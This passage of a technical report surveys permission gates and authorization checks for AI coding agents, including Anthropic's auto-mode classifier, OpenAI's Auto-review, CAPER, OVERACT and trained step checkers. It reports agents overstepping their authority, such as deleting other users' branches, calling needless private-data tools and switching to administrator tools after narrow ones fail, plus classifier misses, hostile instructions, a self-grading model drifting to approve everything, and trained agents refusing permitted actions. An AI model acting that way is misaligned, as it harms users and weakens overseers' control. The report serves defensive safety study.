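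A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Many command-line programs have an option for this. `rsync --dry-run` lists the files it would copy or delete, and `patch --dry-run` reports whether an edit would apply. In many databases, a program can make a change inside a transaction, see how many rows it affects, and then roll the change back. A dry run can reveal that a pattern meant for 3 files matches 300, which the command's syntax wouldn't show.

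Dry runs have limits. Sending an email can't be undone, so a preview can show at most the draft and its recipients. A preview may also skip checks that the real action would face. For example, Git's `push --dry-run` sends no changes to the server, so it can't show whether the server's rules would reject them. The state can also change between the preview and the real action, as a later section discusses.

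In the branch example, the agent could have added `--dry-run` to its delete command to list the branches it was about to remove from the server. Anyone who knew that the user meant only local branches could easily have spotted the mistake in that list, and a classifier that compares actions with the user's request might have too.

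## Permission gates in coding agents

A coding agent with a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can do almost anything its user can do on the computer. It can run the project's tests, delete the project, or log in to a company server with a saved password. Developers therefore put a permission gate between the model and the shell.

### Four ways to control a shell

The simplest gate requires the user's approval for every action. This can mean hundreds of prompts per session, and they are often hard to answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In the paper's example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any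 code in the script to run.

An allow-list lets chosen commands run without asking the user each time. A narrow rule, such as one for `npm test`, permits little, but a rule for every command that starts with `python` permits nearly anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and most of those users had rules about this broad.

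A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, runs by default without network access and can usually change only the current project. These limits apply even when the model runs a command it shouldn't. But a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from deleting a file inside the project that the user wanted to keep, and many ordinary tasks need something outside the sandbox, such as a package from the internet. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

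The fourth option is a classifier, a second language model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced one in March 2026 as Claude Code's auto mode, and in August made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Developers can combine these options, for example by putting a classifier at the edge of a sandbox. Users can also turn the checks off, and may do so if the checks annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them off.

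### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and sends only the third to the classifier.

1. *Harmless tools and narrow rules.* Reading files and searching code run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one for all Python commands, while auto mode is on.
2. *Edits inside the project.* These also run immediately. Anthropic's reasons are that checking every edit would slow down routine coding, and that the user can review edits later through version control.
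3. *Everything else.* Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, either block or allow. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

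The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent's claims, for instance that a branch belongs to it, can't lead the classifier to approve an action. It leaves out tool outputs because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

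This design withholds facts the classifier sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the search or whose job it is. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't come from the agent. For example, according to Anthropic's current documentation, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether there is any.

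The classifier compares each action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It then looks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and finally considers what the user authorized.

### What counts as consent

Auto mode treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to fix it. Anthropic writes that auto mode would block the branch deletion recorded in the company's incident log.

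The current documentation requires a user who approves a blocked action to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. But the classifier reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so it may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen.

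After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run. JevAct, by contrast, lets an action through once the agent has used up its revisions.

### The first error rates

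In March 2026 Anthropic reported the classifier's results on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work and on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also can't include overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

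In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

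How many of the classifier's blocks are correct depends on how often agents overstep. If r is the share of actions that are overeager, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = r(1 − β) / [r(1 − β) + (1 − r)α].

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are overeager. The classifier would block 83 of them, but it would also block about 400 (0.4%) of the other 99,900, so only about one block in six would be correct. The first stage alone would catch 93 overeager actions but block nearly 8,500 ordinary ones, so only about one block in 90 would be correct.

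This is a good reason to send a denial back to the agent first, since otherwise five in six interruptions would be pointless. The same arithmetic means 17 of the 100 overeager actions still run.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests near the limits of what the user authorized. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four tasks: deleting old branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the instruction is, how many items it could cover, and whether it involves a test or live system. For each prompt, fixed rules about ticket number, owner and environment determine which items the agent may touch.

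The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A stronger Claude model judged whether each one stayed within the permitted items, and a person who rechecked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44.

| Actions | Forbidden: blocked | Forbidden: let through | Permitted: blocked | Permitted: let through | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
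| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The gate made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with all permission checks turned off.

The miss rate is still 70.3% without the file edits, so they explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. They also partly reflect the test's design. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it edited the file where the simulated system listed them. On a real storage service, editing a local list would usually delete nothing. However, the classifier still doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project, which is a real gap in projects where files control live servers.

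Most of the difference comes from which forbidden actions each test contains. The 52 in Anthropic's test were conspicuous enough for someone to object to them. Ji and colleagues count any action as forbidden if it touches an item outside the permitted set, and they place permitted and forbidden items side by side. In one task the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. A classifier that receives the command without the list of jobs and owners has little basis for telling these two commands apart.

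It seems to have relied on the apparent size of an action instead. According to Ji and colleagues, it often stopped commands that deleted several branches from the server, but rarely stopped commands that deleted a single branch belonging to another user. It let through 17 of the 22 forbidden actions in the branch tasks, although Anthropic gives a branch cleanup as an example of what auto mode blocks.

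The false-positive rates differ for a similar reason. Nearly every command in AmPermBench resembles a forbidden one, unlike most of a programmer's ordinary commands. The classifier blocked 34.8% of permitted actions when the request concerned a live system, compared with 9.2% on test systems. Some of these blocks are repeats, because the agent often retried a blocked restart and Ji and colleagues counted each attempt.

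Even so, 27 of the 49 blocks in AmPermBench were correct, compared with one in six in the earlier example. The share was higher because more than half of the actions the classifier faced were forbidden, even though it made far more mistakes of both kinds. Anthropic's rates are the better guide to normal daily work, and AmPermBench's to vague requests about shared resources. Ji and colleagues tested one model in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and the information it receives.

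### People compared with the classifier

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. Surveys suggest that many people review permission requests with little care. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully review most agent-written code still often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of seven types of action.

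By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. This may mean people pay more attention to a rare question about the whole task than to a frequent one about a single command. But a user can also reject a plan because it is poorly designed, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

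Anthropic then tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

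| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

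A miss rate of 86% leaves almost no reason to ask. With the stakes used earlier for a tired reviewer (a gain of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a penalty of 1 for asking), asking is the best choice only when the probability that the action is permitted is between about 0.990 and 0.993.

The study is a company's test of its own product, and it has other limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own code. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is commands that are clearly dangerous but not clearly authorized. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is strong evidence that people miss obvious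 dangers when they answer prompts all day. It is much weaker evidence about experts who review a few important commands, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

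These findings make past approvals a poor basis for future permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may repeatedly approve an action out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so repeated approval alone should not be taken to mean that they want the decision automated. An allow-list learned from users' clicks would also include actions they approved without paying attention.

### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

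OpenAI released a comparable gate, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works inside its sandbox without review. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach a website or edit a file, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow the action.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

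OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could learn from a job list who owns a job, but it also reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written to influence it. Anthropic gave up the extra information to avoid that risk.

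Codex handles denials much as Claude Code does. After a denial, it must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user, and it stops after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. The 0.9% it rejected may include some correct rejections, since users who approve nearly everything will have approved some actions they shouldn't have. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic cases written by OpenAI. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but its cases came from actual sessions, so the higher figure doesn't show that Auto-review is better. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

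The figure also excludes actions inside the sandbox. If a user asks an agent to tidy a project and it runs a shell command there that deletes the only copy of a file, the reviewer never sees the command. Auto mode would send that command to its classifier. Codex's approach needs far fewer reviews, but it relies on the user keeping nothing irreplaceable in the sandbox.

### Judging effects instead of text

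Both gates mainly check the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions are listed under "clean" in the project's Makefile. Those instructions might delete only temporary build files, or they might delete the source code as well.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approver called CAPER that works like a database transaction: it runs a command first, then decides whether to keep the result.

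1. *Save.* CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project.
2. *Run.* The command runs in the container with the network disconnected, while a tracing program records what it does. CAPER holds back the output.
3. *Report.* CAPER reduces the trace to a short list of effects: changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. The report is typically under one kilobyte, compared with about 60 for the trace.
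4. *Judge.* A language model compares the effects with the user's request.
5. *Keep or restore.* If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent what was wrong.

The command thus runs only once if the approver accepts it. CAPER amounts to a dry run for programs that have no such option.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a request the obvious way causes harm. The second, which they built, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that judges only the request and the command can't tell the two apart.

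| Approver | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in place of that classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in its own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows use the same agent, approving model and harness, so the difference between them comes from the method of approval. Neither row measures Anthropic's product, which uses a Claude model as its classifier. The hidden-harm tasks favor CAPER by design, so SABER, where CAPER's advantage is smaller, is the fairer comparison. On SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than without any approver (57.4%), mostly because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

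Observing a command's effects mattered most for avoiding false alarms. When the approver saw the whole conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it had to predict the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with CAPER, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The check took about three seconds per command, nearly all of it spent on the model's decision.

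The results also depended on who judged the effects. An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any mistakes. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the 102 hidden-harm tasks ended in harm. The agent undid changes in 66 tasks, and the damage remained in 33 of the other 36.

CAPER can restore only what is inside the container. It cannot undo an email or a change to a remote server, so it disconnects the network. A tool might also behave differently on another run or when it detects the sandbox. In the branch example, the delete command would fail to connect, and the report would show the attempted connection but not which branches the server would lose. The approver would have to judge the deletion much as auto mode does, from the command and the user's four-word message.

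## Getting a model to check its own authority

A permission gate acts only after the agent has chosen an action. The agent could instead check its own authority while choosing. This check needs no extra system because the agent already has the user's request, the conversation and its tool results. But it works only if a model that tends to overstep its authority can also recognize when it is doing so.

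### Calling more tools than a request needs

The OVERACT benchmark by Zhang and colleagues measures this tendency. It has 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and healthcare. Each area has six tools that look up personal information. If a user asks for their checking balance, one tool is enough. An agent that also retrieves their savings and recent purchases doesn't modify anything, but it exposes data the user didn't ask for.

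The benchmark compares the agent's calls with the smallest set of tools that satisfies the literal words of the request. If two sets are equally small, it uses the one that exposes fewer types of personal data. Calls that anticipate what the user might want next count as excess.

Section 2 gave the general threshold for acting without a check. For tool calls, let θ be the probability that the request needs a particular tool, c⁻ the cost of omitting a needed tool, and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. By the same reasoning, an agent that minimizes cost calls the tool when

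θ > τ = c⁺/(c⁻ + c⁺) = 1/(1 + r), where r = c⁻/c⁺.

If omitting a needed tool is nine times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. An agent whose training penalized incomplete answers but not unnecessary lookups would behave as if this ratio were very large. A vague request makes more tools seem relevant, so more of them pass the threshold.

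All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also called only 80% of the tools it needed, compared with 90% to 98% for the others, so restraint alone doesn't explain its low count. The models made almost no excess calls when requests were precise, but called 2.7 times the minimum when requests were vague. Changing how randomly the models sampled had no significant effect. These results fit the threshold account, but they don't show that models weigh downsides this way.

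The standard is strict for vague requests. The benchmark treats "Give me an update on my finances" as a request for the checking balance alone, although many people would expect more. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people rate 340 of the excess calls. The raters considered 93% unwanted when the request was precise and 64% when it was vague. The benchmark overstates the problem for vague requests, but most of the excess calls were still unwanted.

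### Instructions that limit tool use

Zhang and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Instruction | Calls relative to the minimum | Needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
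| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

The exact list worked best, but writing it requires knowing which tools the request needs. When the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Asking for clarification looks worse here than it would in practice, because the benchmark provides no answer and the model can't finish the task. Restating the request didn't help, which suggests that the models understood it and went beyond it anyway.

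### SelfAudit

Zhang and colleagues also designed SelfAudit, a prompt that makes the model review its plan before acting.

1. The model lists the tools it plans to call and explains why each is necessary.
2. It identifies the words in the request that justify each call.
3. It removes every call that the user's words do not justify.
4. It makes the remaining calls.

For the checking-balance request, one model planned three calls. It removed the calls for transactions and savings because the user had mentioned neither.

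The next table separates the effect of justifying calls from the effect of removing them. It covers moderate and vague requests to four models that called many unnecessary tools. The privacy score is the average number of types of personal data that the unnecessary calls exposed per request.

| Prompt | Calls relative to the minimum | Needed tools called | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.28 | 94% | 2.26 |
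| Justify calls only | 2.42 | 96% | 2.46 |
| Remove calls only | 1.74 | 91% | 1.43 |
| Full SelfAudit | 1.68 | 89% | 1.29 |

The full SelfAudit method reduced the privacy score by 43%. Removing calls, without asking the model to justify them, achieved most of this reduction, while justification alone made the score slightly worse. A model can find a reason for nearly any related lookup, so asking for reasons without requiring it to drop any calls may encourage extra ones. A single sentence telling the model to call only strictly required tools reduced the number of calls by 24%, compared with 26% for full SelfAudit.

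Zhang and colleagues also tried a version where the model gave generic explanations and then ran every call. It had no significant effect, and they interpret this as evidence that tying calls to the user's words matters. But this version also lacked the removal step, which could explain the result instead.

SelfAudit also raised the share of needed tools that models missed from 6% to 11%. Its effect on the privacy score varied widely by model, from a 57% fall for DeepSeek-v4-Pro to a 26% rise for DeepSeek-v3, which began calling more tools of every kind. Vague wording can also defeat the method. When a user asked for "the latest on my social media", one model kept four of its five planned calls, including one for account settings, reasoning that "my social media" includes them.

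### Chain-of-Authorization

SelfAudit has to infer the user's authority from the wording of a request. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model explicit permission labels and trains it to compare them before it answers.

The system prompt lists the user's labels and those of the available tools, and any documents the model receives carry their own labels. The model first writes down which permissions the request requires, then which ones the user has, and then whether they match. Only after this does it answer, call a tool or refuse. If C_req is the set of required labels and C_u the set the user holds, the request is authorized when

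C_req ⊆ C_u.

One dataset of phone commands labels each tool by what it affects (system, information or communication) and by whether it reads or writes. A user with only the "communication" and "read" labels could view a message but not send one.

Li and colleagues made the training data by pairing ordinary questions and commands with three kinds of users. A user with all the required labels gets the normal response. A user with the wrong labels gets a refusal, and so does a member of the public with no labels. Standard fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce both the authorization step and the response:

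π(T, Y | X) = π(T | X) π(Y | X, T),

where X is the labeled input, T the written authorization step and Y the response.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all unauthorized requests across five datasets. On phone commands from authorized users, the models' accuracy was between 94.5% and 96.1%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad exam in which the researchers gave each of 57 subjects its own label, authorized users got correct answers 3 to 10 percentage points less often than with ordinary fine-tuning. These accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from false refusals.

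The written step affects the model's response. When Li and colleagues inserted a false statement that the permissions did not match, the refusal rate for authorized requests rose from 0% to 100%. This makes the model's decision easier to inspect, but a mistake in the written step can determine the outcome.

Li and colleagues do not report a separate test on permission structures absent from training. The method adds each label to the model's vocabulary as a new token, so a company that created a new role would probably have to retrain the model.

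For tool calls, a harness that has the labels can also compare them exactly with ordinary code. The trained check is more useful when the required permission depends on the meaning of a question, such as whether answering it would reveal restricted knowledge. Labels don't resolve the branch example, where the user had permission to delete the server branches but hadn't asked for them to be deleted.

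### What developers ask of their models

Developers' documents ask models to respect even limits that nobody has written as labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says highly autonomous work should take place within an agreed scope, which should cover the subgoals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the model must stop for clarification or approval. The model should not extend the scope on its own, for example by acquiring new login credentials.

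Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says a good professional stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do. It advises particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If the model can't find a way to do a task as specified, the constitution says it is better to report this than to get around a safeguard. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 similarly says it is better for a model to fail a task than to work around the rules.

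These documents describe intended behavior, which greater capability doesn't guarantee. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models overstepped their authority more often, although most tasks could be completed within the limits.

Accepting failure rather than using a workaround is hardest for a model when a permitted method has just failed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated tasks. Each task had three tools with narrow powers and three with broader powers, such as an administrator's override, and any of the six could complete it. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a broad tool unnecessarily in 53 tasks. It chose a broad tool first in only five of these, and in the other 48 it switched to one after one or two narrow tools had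 failed.

### Rewarding restraint

Yang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably teach models to avoid broad tools they don't need. They tested two small models that other researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests. After training, one refused 79.5% of harmful requests, up from none, but its unnecessary use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's unnecessary use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

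They therefore trained models specifically to prefer narrow tools. The models first imitated 1,994 examples and then practiced with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in several of the chess studies. The main part of the reward was

- 1 for completing the task with narrow tools alone;
- 0.3 for using a broad tool after trying every narrow one;
- −1 for using a broad tool earlier;
- 0.1 for any other result.

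An unfinished attempt that didn't use a broad tool therefore scored better than one that turned to a broad tool too early, much as the developers recommend in their documents. For Qwen3-8B, unnecessary use of broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by no more than one point.

The tests do not show whether the model still uses a broad tool when it needs one. In training, every narrow tool worked on the second attempt, so a model that never used a broad tool could earn the full reward. The evaluation tasks worked the same way.

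*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) shows how this kind of training can go too far. Yu used the verdicts of a rule-based gate to train Qwen3-8B on office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the text the model read contained hostile instructions. Training raised the probability of successful runs in which the gate would have allowed every action, relative to runs that ended just after an action the gate would have blocked.

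On new tasks, the share of runs with a forbidden action fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the overall success rate rose slightly, from 35.5% to 39.9%. A control version that learned from failed runs without violations still had a forbidden action in 31.9% of its runs. The model therefore learned something from the gate's verdicts that it did not learn from failures in general.

But part of the improvement came from avoiding useful tools. In the main training run, success on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, because the model stopped creating calendar events even when the user asked for them. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. In a separate experiment with airline customer service, the trained agent made no changes in 60 conversations. It still succeeded in 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the original model, because some tasks require no change. A developer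 who looked only at violations and success could wrongly conclude that training had improved the agent.

Yu argues that training must include both permitted and forbidden uses of an action. Otherwise, the model may learn to avoid the tool rather than when it is allowed to use it. Including both is not always sufficient, since the training data included 25 legitimate calendar events.

### Training a separate checker at each step

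A developer can also train a second model to check each step, as Chen and colleagues did with Safety Sentry. In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a checker with about seven billion parameters reads the request, the earlier steps and the proposed tool call. It briefly explains its reasoning and then makes three judgments: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to hostile instructions, and whether the call is safe. GRPO trains it with the reward

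reward = 1 − (number of wrong judgments)/3.

The checker earns two-thirds of the reward if it rates a call correctly but misses the call's connection to hostile instructions. Rewarding all three judgments produced fewer false positives than rewarding the safety rating alone.

On 1,220 tool calls from tasks with hostile instructions, the trained checker caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls. Its accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, caught every unsafe call in the same test but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

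The response to an alarm had a large effect on task success. With GPT-4o as the agent, Mou and colleagues tried two responses to alarms from the same checker. One stopped the task, while the other gave the agent the checker's explanation and let it continue.

| Response to an alarm | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
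| Explain the problem and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The explanation allowed the agent to drop the hostile instruction and return to the user's task. With a different agent, Qwen2.5-14B, the same method reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.8% but left task completion almost unchanged. The large gain in completed tasks may therefore be specific to agents that are easily distracted by attacks.

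*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate checker that gains 0.5 for passing a safe action, loses 0.5 for blocking one, and loses more for passing an unsafe one. Adding this training to a system that already learned written safety rules from experience reduced unsafe outcomes from 18.0% to 14.0%. Task success rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.1%, so the checker did not improve safety merely by blocking more actions.

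### When the same model acts and judges

A model that misreads a request when it chooses an action may misread it again when it checks that action (Section 1). For example, SelfAudit might not catch the branch deletion, because the agent could justify it by citing the word "branches" in the request.

Training can make this worse if the model also provides its own reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that learns to answer requests and to grade its answers with the same parameters. It can earn more reward by answering better or by grading more leniently. Without a safeguard, the model drifted toward approving almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps. Yu's method avoids this problem because the verdicts come from a fixed program, though the model can still learn that program's mistakes.

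A second model is not fully independent either. When Zhang and colleagues compared different models on OVERACT, an average pair shared 76% of the distinct unnecessary calls that either model made. A reviewing model from another company might therefore find the same unnecessary calls reasonable.

A harness can give a separate reviewer the same conversation and tool results that the agent has, as OpenAI's Auto-review does. This weakens the usual argument for self-checks, which is that only the agent has the full context. Context does matter, since the verifier that Kang and colleagues tested on airline tasks became useless for permitted changes when it could not read the conversation. But the harness can also withhold text that might mislead a separate reviewer, whereas the agent has already read any hostile web page it opened.

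The evidence therefore favors combining a self-check with an outside gate. After Yu's training, the gate had to intervene in 8.8% of runs instead of 39.2%, and it could block the forbidden actions the model still attempted.

But as the agent improves, a larger share of the gate's blocks will be mistaken. In the earlier example with Anthropic's error rates, 100 of 100,000 actions were overeager and about one block in six was correct. If a self-check prevented 75 of those overeager actions and the gate's error rates stayed the same, only about one block in 20 would be correct. The agent would be safer, but a person reviewing the blocks would have even more reason to stop reading them.

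## Keeping a check valid until the action runs

A check describes the environment when the check runs, but the action takes effect later. If something changes in between, a correct check can lead to a forbidden action, as with the line-numbered edits that overwrote the wrong code after a file had changed. This gap between time of check and time of use, known as TOCTOU, has long been a problem in operating systems and databases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists authorization that a system checks once and then treats as permanently valid among four root causes of the safety problems of coding agents.

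### How a correct check goes out of date

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the branches on the server that are already merged, meaning all their commits (saved changes) are also in the main branch.

| Time | Event | Is `fix-login` merged? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent confirms that the branch's last commit, `a1f3`, is in the main branch | Yes |
| 10:00:20 | A colleague pushes a new commit, `c7d9`, to the branch | No |
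| 10:00:40 | The agent deletes the branch | No |

The agent's check was correct when made, but the user's permission no longer covered this branch by the time the agent deleted it. The delete command specifies the branch, not the commit the agent looked at, so the server accepts it and reports success.

If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that at least one falls in a gap of length T is

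1 − exp(−λT).

If a record changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes between the check and the action is about 0.0003% for a gap of 10 milliseconds, 1.7% for a minute, and 63% for an hour. An ordinary program often acts within milliseconds of checking. An agent may generate text for a minute between the two tool calls, or wait an hour for someone to approve the second one.

Agents often fail to notice such changes. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had agents book clinic appointments and changed the location of a session after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help, and in 2 of 16 when the confirmation page included a link and a reminder to check the source. It succeeded in 15 when the page showed the current location. In a second task, the limit on an insurance payout changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5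 looked up the policy again without prompting and succeeded all ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only once in ten tries, but nine times when it saw the current policy again. An agent's habit of rechecking in one application is therefore weak evidence that it will recheck in another.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what happens when the approval itself changes. The prompt allowed each agent to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorized change.

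| Agent | No signal | Status tool available | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 32 | 10 |

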